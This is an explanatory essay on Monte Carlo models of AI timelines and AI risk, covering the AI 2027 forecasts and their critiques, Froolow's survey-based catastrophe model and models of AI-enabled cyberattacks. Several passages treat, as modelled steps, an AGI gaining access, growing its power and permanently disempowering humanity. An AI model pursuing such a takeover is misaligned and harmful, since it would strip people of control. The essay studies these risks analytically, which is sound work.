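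| Input | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | Fixed |
| Horizon needed (Lifland) | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Horizon needed (Jurkovic) | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Companies' lead over their public models | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

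Each run draws the uncertain inputs from lognormal distributions with these ranges and also draws the shape of the growth curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before ("superexponential" growth), and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more time.

With 2,000 working hours to a year, going from 15 minutes to 10 years takes about 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they take 73 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the total falls to 37 months. In the program, better AI also speeds up AI research, which shortens the wait further.

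The second model, which Lifland trusts more, starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to cross seven gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. The gap sizes are positively correlated, because if one gap is hard to cross, the others probably are too.

The table shows the results with Lifland's inputs, before and after he revised both models in May 2025.

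| Model | Most likely year | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, April | 2026 | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
| Time horizon, May | 2027 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April | 2027 | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May | 2027 or 2028 | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |

The median is later than the mode in every row, because simulated arrival dates can fall decades after the mode but not before the simulation starts. Lifland and Jurkovic also published their final forecasts, adjusted for what the models leave out. In April, Lifland's adjusted median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

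### Why the scenario used 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, led the *AI 2027* project. When the team began the first draft in early 2024, 2027 was his median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches top human experts at almost everything. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, "and because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that AI arrives sooner in it than in about 80% of the futures the team could imagine.

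Some readers found this misleading. They argued that the story should have been set in 2029 or 2030, since the authors' medians ran from 2028 to the early 2030s, and that the public may dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes uneventfully. Lifland replied that a modal year is acceptable if it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. Others defended the early date as a warning, arguing that people need to hear about a severe risk that could arrive soon, even if it probably won't.

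The choice of year was defensible by Lifland's standard, because 2027 was around the 20th percentile according to Alexander, and the launch post disclosed the later medians. But many more people saw the title than read the launch post, and the title doesn't give a percentile. The AI Futures Project has since added a paragraph to the scenario's foreword stressing that its authors were never confident in the 2027 date.

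The events within the story raise a similar problem, since a chain of most likely steps tends to understate the total time and can leave out surprises. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks each month's most likely outcome will never include it, although it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. Lifland says the team tried to avoid this but probably still included too few surprises.

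### Comparing an old mode with a new median

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a rebuilt model with later dates. The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", in a story that the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

In January, the AI Futures Project objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared its old modal year with the new model's run at median inputs. The Washington Post had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. All four attributed the run to Kokotajlo, but it used Lifland's inputs, which the project's website showed by default.

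Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030. If "2028" means the middle of the year, as the project assumes in its charts, the delay is about two and a half years. Measuring from the old modal year of 2027 adds another year, but only because it compares a mode with a median. Lifland's median had moved from 2031 to January 2035. The newspapers were right that both men now expected AGI later, but their comparisons didn't measure how much later.

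The project accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently reported its old medians or its new mode. It published a table that lists the three statistics separately and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The most thorough critique of the April model came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Its main target is the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, then n doublings take

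T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months.

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T/0.1. With T = 4.5, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. Solving the formula for the horizon after t months gives

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58).

| Months after March 2025 | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
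|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | 8 hours | 24 hours |
| 40 | 3 weeks | 240 years |
| 44 | 5.5 weeks | 9 million years |
| 45 | 6.4 weeks | Infinite |

The starting horizon has no effect on the 45-month limit. If AI had started at 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, it would need about 36 more doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. On the superexponential curve, the shorter starting horizon delays a 10-year horizon by only eight months.

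A Reddit user lowered the starting level of AI in the full simulation. The distribution still peaked in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035. The peak comes from runs that used the superexponential curve, on which a lower start barely changes the date. The median moved because more than half of the runs used one of the other two curves, on which a lower start delays the date by many years. Anyone who looked only at the mode would have concluded that the starting level hardly mattered.

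Lifland and Jurkovic reply to this kind of test that a user who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of superexponential growth, because Lifland considers such growth less likely at short horizons. That is reasonable, but the April program didn't link the two inputs, and the test showed what happens when a user changes only one.

As titotal acknowledges, a curve that becomes infinite can still be a fair approximation over a short period, and the simulation stops using it once AI reaches the required horizon. The stronger objection is that METR's data, only 11 points, could not support this particular curve. A superexponential curve and a gentler one, each with three parameters, fit the data about equally well, yet by 2030 the first predicts an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. The April model also fixed the 10% figure in every run, so the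 spread of results left out the authors' uncertainty about one of the model's most influential parameters.

To show how much the choice of curve matters, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend with the same data, but did not endorse any of them. Two reach Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2026, one each in mid-2027, mid-2029 and 2031, and one never reaches it.

Some of the other problems concerned how the authors presented the model:

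- The "exponential" runs also grew faster than exponentially, because the program applied the research speed-up to every run.
- The authors fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which suggested that AI would match the best humans in 2026. The simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement instead, and Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.
- A widely shared graph of "AI 2027's prediction" did not come from the model at all. Lifland compared it with simulated runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that it didn't represent them.

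The formula for the research speed-up also failed a simple check. When extended back to 2022, it implied that AI research was more than 60% faster in 2025 than it had been then, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI tools was 3 to 30%.

### The authors' replies and changes

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and promised to correct them, but did not accept the overall verdict. They argued that a forecast based only on well-measured trends would have to leave out very important factors, and that their model was still the least bad one available. They also thought the gentler curve was less plausible than their own. After the May changes, their models still gave a roughly 25 to 40% chance of a superhuman coder arriving by the end of 2027.

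The case for superexponential growth is mainly conceptual. Lifland argues on AXRP that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five, because an AI that can complete a 100-year task already knows how to plan and correct its mistakes. Titotal doubts this, partly because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones.

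Even if Lifland is right about where the trend ends, his argument doesn't establish when it will get there. If each doubling takes 1% less time than the last, the curve still becomes infinite, but after 450 months instead of 45. Lifland says the method's two biggest limitations are the difficulty of setting the curve's shape and how much people disagree about the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

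Lifland's May revision dealt with some of titotal's objections before the critique appeared. It treated the 10% figure as uncertain and let superexponential growth begin later in a run, with a probability that rises as horizons lengthen. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which made the time-horizon model's median 13 months later. In total, the revision moved that model's median by 18 months and the other model's by 15. Lifland and Jurkovic later disclosed a programming error. They had meant AI to make research 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point to a superhuman coder, but the program could make it 3.06 times as fast. The error had changed the median by about nine months.

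AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) compares the old time-horizon model with the rebuilt one, using Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth in both. A superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 in the old model and in December 2031 in the new one. About two years of the delay came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding. Updated inputs, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added about a year.

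The shape of the curve still mattered in the rebuilt model. When Kokotajlo switched to a constant doubling time and left his other inputs alone, the model's date for the full automation of coding moved five years later, to 2034. He was unsure whether the other inputs should stay the same, since the horizon needed may depend on the curve. Lifland now gives superexponential growth a probability of about 90%, but allows its strength to vary widely.

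### Three ways to anchor the model

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added two alternatives to METR's time horizons. All three methods estimate when a company will have an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Their favourite method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's engineers. It assumes the gain, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the authors derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027.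 The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company to the level it might reach when an automated coder arrives.

The three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently", and became slightly more confident in his forecast. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. Kokotajlo also partly deferred to Lifland's judgement when he chose a five-month doubling time.

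The three methods also feed into the same larger model. Each sets the capability level needed for an automated coder, and the model then calculates when AI will reach that level, using the same assumptions about computing power, staff and research speed. An error in those assumptions would shift all three dates together. The agreement between the dates is therefore some evidence that the capability level is about right, but it hardly tests the rest of the model.

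Kokotajlo also compared events with the scenario itself. The group estimated that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75%, a milestone set for the start of 2027 would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. The percentage depends on which measures are averaged. Second Thoughts criticized an earlier estimate of 65% because it mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the estimated speed-up from AI was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. The *AI 2027* team replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's figures.

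The forecasters then used their judgement to adjust the model's output. The table shows their adjusted forecasts for an automated coder in August 2026, assuming development goes as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
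| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

With Brendan Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. One of his reasons was that progress might slow if AI's reliability and honesty improve more slowly than its technical skill. He also allowed for unknown problems, which he thought would shift the median later. His reduction roughly doubles the chance that an automated coder arrives after January 2035, from a little over 10% to 20%.

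Lifland also moved his dates later, to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had done the same in April 2025, when the benchmarks-and-gaps model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he chose 2030. By August 2026 he thought his own date looked more accurate than the model's. Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier by one month. The three forecasters disagree much more about how late an automated coder could arrive than about how soon, with 90th percentiles 40 years apart and 10th percentiles five months apart.

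The group also discovered that its members had been answering different questions. It had implied in its documents that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but some members had explicitly assumed there would be none. This may partly explain the earlier differences between their dates.

### The November 2026 forecasts

Less than three months later, the group's dates moved sharply earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4%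 chance of a speed-up that large by November.

All the authors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

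METR's estimate was the biggest reason for the change. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration throughout METR's range, the speed-up from AI could be from about 1.2 to 2.5. The low end would have been much closer to what the model predicted.

Several simple extrapolations support the new dates. One extends the recent improvement in AI's research judgement and gives July or September 2027. Another extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated and gives late 2027. A third uses staff estimates of how much faster AI makes them and gives mid-2028. None accounts for further acceleration from automation, so the true dates could be earlier, though self-reports may exaggerate the gains. The extrapolations rely on different measurements, which makes them more independent than August's three methods, but much of the data comes from one company.

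The authors also kept only the runs of the existing model in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median arrival date of a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the speed-up in the remaining runs grew more slowly than in most runs that met only the first condition.

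Filtering is a sensible way to update a model whose structure is right, but the structure becomes suspect when the data fall in a range to which the model assigned less than 4% probability. Suppose an analyst had thought the model had a 90% chance of being sound and an unspecified rival had the other 10%. Suppose also that such a speed-up was 40% likely under the rival. After the observation, the rival would be slightly more probable than the model. The filtered runs all follow the old equations, so their narrower range of dates does not reflect this doubt. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for the model's failure, including wrong inputs and wrong equations, but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they think any errors are very unlikely to change the main result.

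### Whether the model was sound and whether its dates prove right

A superhuman coder in 2027 would match the scenario's title, but it wouldn't show that the April 2025 model was sound. Titotal's objections concerned the evidence for the curve at the time, which a correct date would not change. If no superhuman coder arrived by the end of 2027, that wouldn't refute the model either, because a model that gives a 30% chance of arrival by then still leaves a 70% chance that none arrives. The 80% range of the April time-horizon model ran from 2025 to 2039, so almost any date in the next decade would have been consistent with it.

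The April model's assumption about the research speed-up may prove more accurate than the rebuilt model's prediction, even though the programming error helped to produce it. The April model assumed that AI would accelerate research strongly well before it could fully automate coding. The rebuilt model corrected the error, added diminishing returns and predicted much less acceleration. METR's estimate now suggests that the better-built model's prediction was too low, and Lifland and colleagues put the current speed-up about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

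titotal could be right about the model even if AI does not arrive late. Most of the six curves reached a superhuman coder within ten years, and titotal declined to offer a rival forecast.

Predictions about quantities measurable along the way test a model better than its final date does, because they can be checked sooner and there are more of them. The model did badly on one such test, the speed-up in November 2026. The doubling time of METR's horizons could be another, since the superexponential curve requires it to keep shrinking. But Lifland's interviewer on AXRP, who worked at METR at the time, said AI was already close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Without longer tasks, METR may be unable to tell the competing curves apart.

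## Simulated probabilities of AI catastrophe and AI-enabled harm

A model of AI arrival dates produces a date in each run. Models of the harm AI could do often produce a probability instead, such as the chance that AI permanently takes power from humanity. If the inputs are uncertain, the analyst can repeatedly draw them at random and calculate the probability they imply, which gives an ensemble of probabilities. Each run calculates the risk of the disaster rather than simulating whether it happens, so if half of the results are below 3%, half of the sampled combinations of inputs imply a risk below 3%.

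### The Fermi paradox

A well-known use of the method addresses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations even though plausible estimates suggest the galaxy should contain many. These estimates usually come from the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the number of suitable planets per star and the chance that life arises on one. In 2018, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that the paradox disappears once the calculation accounts for how little anyone knows about these factors.

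An example from their paper multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a given star has a civilization. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its mean of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars has 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it has none is practically zero. Drawing the factors at random leaves the average at 100 but makes the galaxy empty about 21% of the time. A few low draws make the product tiny, while occasional galaxies with thousands of civilizations keep the average at 100.

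For the Drake equation itself, Sandberg and his co-authors also collected published estimates of each factor. In each run of the simulation, they picked one estimate per factor at random and multiplied them, so a single run could combine an optimistic estimate for planets with a pessimistic one for life.

### Froolow's simulation of AI catastrophe

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable funder, offered prizes for arguments that would change its mind about AI. It estimated a 15% risk of catastrophe if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is built, and said a figure as low as 3% would greatly change its plans. A health economist who writes as Froolow entered the contest with *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which applies the method from the Fermi paper to AI.

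The model comes from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who divided the path to catastrophe into six steps that must all happen. Multiplying his probabilities gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to about 10%. Froolow adapted the steps to the Future Fund's question and surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Each probability in the table assumes that AGI exists and that the earlier steps have happened.

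| Step | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| AGI that reliably does what people intend is much harder to build than AGI that only seems to | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately orders the AGI to cause a catastrophe | 62.5% |
| The AGI gets access to things that let it do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 57.0% |
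| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six steps | 18.7% |

Froolow then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Froolow's headline figure was the geometric mean of the odds, which came to 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the same runs was about 9.7%, which several critics said should have been the headline.

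The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. To find the geometric mean of several odds, the analyst averages their logarithms and converts the result back. This gives extreme probabilities much more influence than an arithmetic mean does. For example, the arithmetic mean of 50% and 99% is 74.5%. The corresponding odds are 1 and 99, and their geometric mean is about 9.9, which is equivalent to a probability of 91%.

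The averages in the table are also geometric means of odds, which explains much of the apparent effect of the simulation. Because the runs draw each step independently, their arithmetic mean should equal the product of the six arithmetic averages. Froolow later calculated that product as 9.74%, almost the same as the mean of the runs. The fall from 18.7% to 9.7% therefore comes from using arithmetic means for the answers, and the further fall to 1.6% comes from using the geometric mean of odds for the runs. The geometric mean of odds raised the result when Froolow applied it to the steps, where some answers were close to 100%, and lowered it when he applied it to the products, many of which were close to zero.

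### The probability for a single bet

Suppose a fair coin decides which of two bags a ball comes from. Each bag holds 100 balls, with 1 black ball in the first and 50 in the second. Over many repetitions, a black ball appears 25.5% of the time, which is the arithmetic mean of 1% and 50%. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9.1%. A bookmaker who believed that figure would charge $9.13 for a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is black, and would lose about $16 per ticket on average.

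The same reasoning applies to an event that can happen only once. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50% should assign the event a 25.5% probability, because an event's overall probability is the average of its probabilities under each possibility, weighted by how likely each possibility is. The mean was a poor guide in the Fermi example because it was an average number of civilizations, while the question was how likely that number was to be zero. Here each run gives the probability of the event itself, so the arithmetic mean across runs is the event's overall probability.

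The overall probability in Froolow's ensemble can't be 1.6%, because about 5% of the runs have a risk of at least 50%, and these alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the average.

The geometric mean also depends heavily on how small the small probabilities are. If the safer bag had one black ball in a million instead of one in 100, the chance of drawing black would fall only from 25.5% to 25.0%, but the geometric mean of the odds would give 0.1% instead of 9.1%. A single zero would make it zero. Froolow had to change answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99% before calculating odds. When he later dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

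### What the full distribution can show

Froolow defended the geometric mean only weakly and said that the distribution mattered more than any average. A funder might choose one strategy if the risk is very low and another if it is very high, and a third might be best for a medium risk. Froolow recommended spending more on finding out which situation we are in.

The spread of an ensemble can show how much such research is worth. Suppose a disaster would cost a company $100 million, and its probability is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. A $20 million safeguard would prevent it entirely. Without more information, the company should buy the safeguard, because the expected loss from the disaster is $25.5 million. A study that revealed the true probability would let the company skip the safeguard if the risk is 1%, leaving an expected loss of $1 million. Its average cost would then fall from $20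 million to $10.5 million, so the study is worth up to $9.5 million. If the company knew that the probability was 25.5%, the study would be worth nothing. The mean is the same in both cases, so only the distribution shows whether research could help.

To see which questions mattered most, Froolow compared runs with a risk below 3% to runs with a risk above 35%. The two groups differed most on whether someone would deliberately order an AGI to cause a catastrophe and on whether an AGI's power would grow until it disempowered humanity. Since a deliberate catastrophe would also be terrible, he suggested concentrating research on the second question, whether people could contain an AGI that was trying to take over.

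This use of the distribution assumes that the spread between runs reflects facts that research could uncover, but a survey of single probabilities can't establish that. Suppose one respondent believes the outcome is as random as a coin toss. Another believes that making AGI safe is either easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk, and has no idea which. Both would answer 50%. A study of how hard the problem is could move the second respondent's answer close to 1% or 99%, but it wouldn't change the first's. Froolow's spread comes from disagreement between people, which is related to what research could reveal but doesn't measure it.

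### Pooling several people's forecasts

Geometric means are better justified when several people forecast the same event. Defenders of the geometric mean of odds point out that it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median in two large tests on past forecasts. One of them did not consider Froolow's choice of average a major fault. This defender thought the main mistake was treating the answers about different steps as independent, and that Froolow should have pooled each person's overall estimate instead.

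The geometric mean of odds also changes with new evidence as one person's odds would. Suppose two forecasters give 1% and 50%, and then both see evidence that doubles the odds. Their forecasts become 2% and 67%, and the geometric mean of their odds doubles too. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities rises from 25.5% to 34.3%, which raises the odds by a factor of only about 1.5.

The formula does no harm in this setting if each forecaster has already weighed the possibilities. An extreme forecast then suggests that the forecaster has strong evidence, so giving it more influence can improve the result. A simulated run is different because nobody believes the risk is exactly what one random combination of answers implies.

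Froolow's survey also asked people directly for the overall risk, which is the usual kind of forecast. Pooled using the geometric mean of odds, their answers gave 23.2%. The same people's answers about the six steps implied much less risk. When Froolow multiplied each person's six answers and pooled the products in the same way, the result was 2.3%.

Some of this gap may come from how people answer questions about chains of events. Respondents may hesitate to give a probability near 100%, or fail to assume that all the earlier steps have already happened. Six answers of 80% multiply to 26%, but six of 95% multiply to 74%. The respondents' overall estimates may also be too high, and breaking the problem into steps may correct them. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, so the choice between asking for one number or six can matter as much as the averaging formula.

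The estimate also depends on whether a model multiplies the probabilities of the steps needed for catastrophe or of those needed for survival. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued that catastrophe may be the default outcome, which people can avoid only if several things go right. Multiplying the uncertain probabilities of those things makes survival look unlikely. With six independent steps that each have a 50% chance, the risk of catastrophe is about 98% if survival requires all six and about 2% if catastrophe does.

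### Steps that rise and fall together

Picking each step's answer from a different respondent assumes that the answers are unrelated. Suppose a path to disaster has two steps, each of which is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. If the two probabilities are independent, the four combinations give products of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, and the mean is 25%. If the probabilities always move together, only the 1% and 81% cases remain, and the mean is 41%. In general,

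mean of the product = product of the means + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the two probabilities vary together, and here it is 0.16. The effect grows with the number of steps. With six steps of this kind, the mean is 1.6% if they are independent and 27% if they all move together.

Several of Froolow's steps probably depend on common causes. If AI turns out to be far more powerful than people expect, companies will be keener to deploy it, it will gain access to more important systems, and it will be harder to stop. Respondents may also be generally optimistic or pessimistic, which would affect all their answers.

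Froolow found some correlation between the answers, mostly involving the difficulty of building AGI that does what people intend, and called dependence the strongest objection to the study. Keeping each person's six answers together, instead of mixing answers from different respondents, raised the arithmetic mean risk from about 9.7% to 17.3%, although gaps in the survey data make the comparison inexact.

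Keeping each person's answers together doesn't always solve this problem. If the answers are correlated because the steps really have common causes, separating them loses information. If they are correlated because some people are pessimistic about everything, mixing answers from different people could cancel part of that bias. The 9.7% and the 17.3% reflect different assumptions about why people disagree, and the survey didn't ask respondents for their reasons.

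### Racing against the clock

A follow-up essay by Froolow changed the model's structure. Carlsmith's model covers whether each step happens but not when, so it can't represent whether research to prevent an AI catastrophe would succeed before the catastrophe happened. Froolow added dates from the same survey, so that a solution to the problem of making AI safe, or another disaster such as a pandemic, could come first.

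To isolate the effect of timing, Froolow fixed the probability of each step at its mean and drew only the dates at random. The risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, a drop of about a third. Some of that probability moved to other disasters, so the total risk of disaster in the model fell by less.

Moving the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to find a solution. A run with every date at its median would have missed this effect. The median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the survey asked, and the median date for a solution was 2060, so the solution would arrive too late to help. Random draws capture the effect because they include cases where the solution comes before the catastrophe, as about 20% of respondents expected.

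The new structure has its own doubtful assumptions. It assumes that researchers solve the safety problem all at once, after which the risk from out-of-control AI drops to zero. They may instead solve it in stages, and a company could still deploy an unsafe system after a solution exists. Drawing the dates separately also repeats the earlier problem with dependence, because a person who expects an early catastrophe may also expect a late solution. Froolow claimed only that a single overlooked assumption about structure could change the answer by a third, not that the new model was better in every way.

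### Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Attacks on computer systems are a more promising subject for simulation than the end of human control, because they already happen and leave some records. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates an expected yearly loss:

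attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

A cyberattack's chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, such as breaking into a network, moving through it and stealing data. Small improvements at each step therefore compound. An attack with five steps succeeds 33% of the time if each step has an 80% chance of success, and 59% of the time if AI raises each chance to 90%.

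Murray and colleagues first estimated each input for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help, then for attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and finally for attackers with an AI that could solve every task in two tests of hacking skill. Both AI cases assume that attackers have unrestricted access, and the models leave out new defences that companies might adopt in response.

No data link a test score to the number of successful attacks, so the researchers asked 43 cybersecurity specialists for estimates, and nine agreed to take part. These nine estimated the inputs for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, then discussed their answers and estimated again. Each person made about 50 estimates and gave a range and a written reason for each. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used five simulated experts, each an instance of the language model Claude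 Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as a different kind of specialist. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The human experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. The researchers treated the best guess as a mode, but they didn't combine the modes directly. They used them with the ranges to fit a full distribution for each input. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they chose a PERT distribution, which has fixed limits and a mean of

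(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If an input lies between 10 and 200 and is most likely to be 20, its mean is about 48. Using only the best guess would set the input to 20, less than half its mean.

Each run draws all its inputs from the distributions of one randomly chosen expert. If that expert expects both more attackers and more damage, the run uses those estimates together, whereas Froolow's method would have separated them. The full set of runs reflects both the experts' disagreement and each expert's own uncertainty.

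### The reported means and spread

In seven of the nine scenarios, the mean loss was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, and amateur phishing had the largest relative increase. The more capable AI raised the losses further. Murray and colleagues report each result as a multiple of the mean loss without AI, with a bar showing the middle half of the runs. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

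For ransomware against small businesses, the human experts' results were so skewed that more than three quarters of the runs were below the mean.

The simulated experts predicted a much smaller increase for this scenario, in places more than ten times smaller. Their probability estimates differed from the human ones by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The total can differ greatly even when most of the inputs agree, because the formula multiplies three quantities. If all three were 70% lower, the loss would be 37 times smaller.

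In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The simulated experts said this was because the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the model without AI, which cut off the upper tail and lowered the mean. In the PERT example, reducing the highest value from 200 to 60 lowers the mean from 48 to 25, although the most likely value is still 20. Part of the apparent benefit of AI may therefore come from how the simulated experts set their ranges.

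The human estimates also had flaws. One expert's value for attacks with AI was a third of the value without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the second figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Experts further from the group's average tended to give wider ranges, as one would hope, but this relationship varied from almost nonexistent to strong.

Each run in these ensembles gives an expected yearly loss, so the spread across runs shows uncertainty about that expectation and leaves out the variation from one year to the next. If everyone knew that an attack had a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion, every run would give an expected loss of $100 million. The ensemble would have no spread, although the actual loss in any year would be either zero or $10 billion. The 95th percentile is therefore a pessimistic estimate of the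 expected yearly loss, not the loss in a bad year. To get an exceedance curve for a single year, the analyst would also have to simulate whether each attack happens and how much damage it does.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the damage from an attack is probably heavy-tailed and that experts have difficulty estimating extremes intuitively. They suggest modelling the tail separately. The PERT distribution is a poor choice for the tail because no run can exceed its upper limit.

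### Independence, validation and the case for several models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists what such models still lack, based on a workshop with 22 experts. Murray is a co-author, so the paper partly reflects the views of people who build these models.

Most current models assume that their inputs are independent, which the paper says is "rarely justified". An AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from security tools, so the chances of success at the two steps should rise together. As in the two-step example, ignoring such a link makes the mean too low. Sampling one expert at a time captures only part of the link, because the draws from that expert's distributions are still independent. Modelling every link would require an estimate for each pair of inputs that could be related, which means 10 estimates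 for a model with five inputs and 45 for a model with ten. Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in these estimates could cancel the benefit, and they see this as a reason to keep models small.

Validation is harder still because the AI catastrophes that these models describe have not happened, whereas insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods. Modellers can partly compensate by varying the inputs and checking whether the ranking of the most important ones stays the same. A stable ranking shows that the result doesn't depend on small errors in the inputs, though a wrong model can also be stable. Experiments on single steps in a model provide better evidence. For example, researchers can give some novices access to an AI, withhold it from others, and compare how many in each group complete a hacking task. If the model assumed that AI doubles the success rate and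 the experiment finds an increase of a tenth, the modellers know which input to correct. Such trials can't measure the effect of AI systems that don't exist yet, or realistically test how a state's best hackers would use AI.

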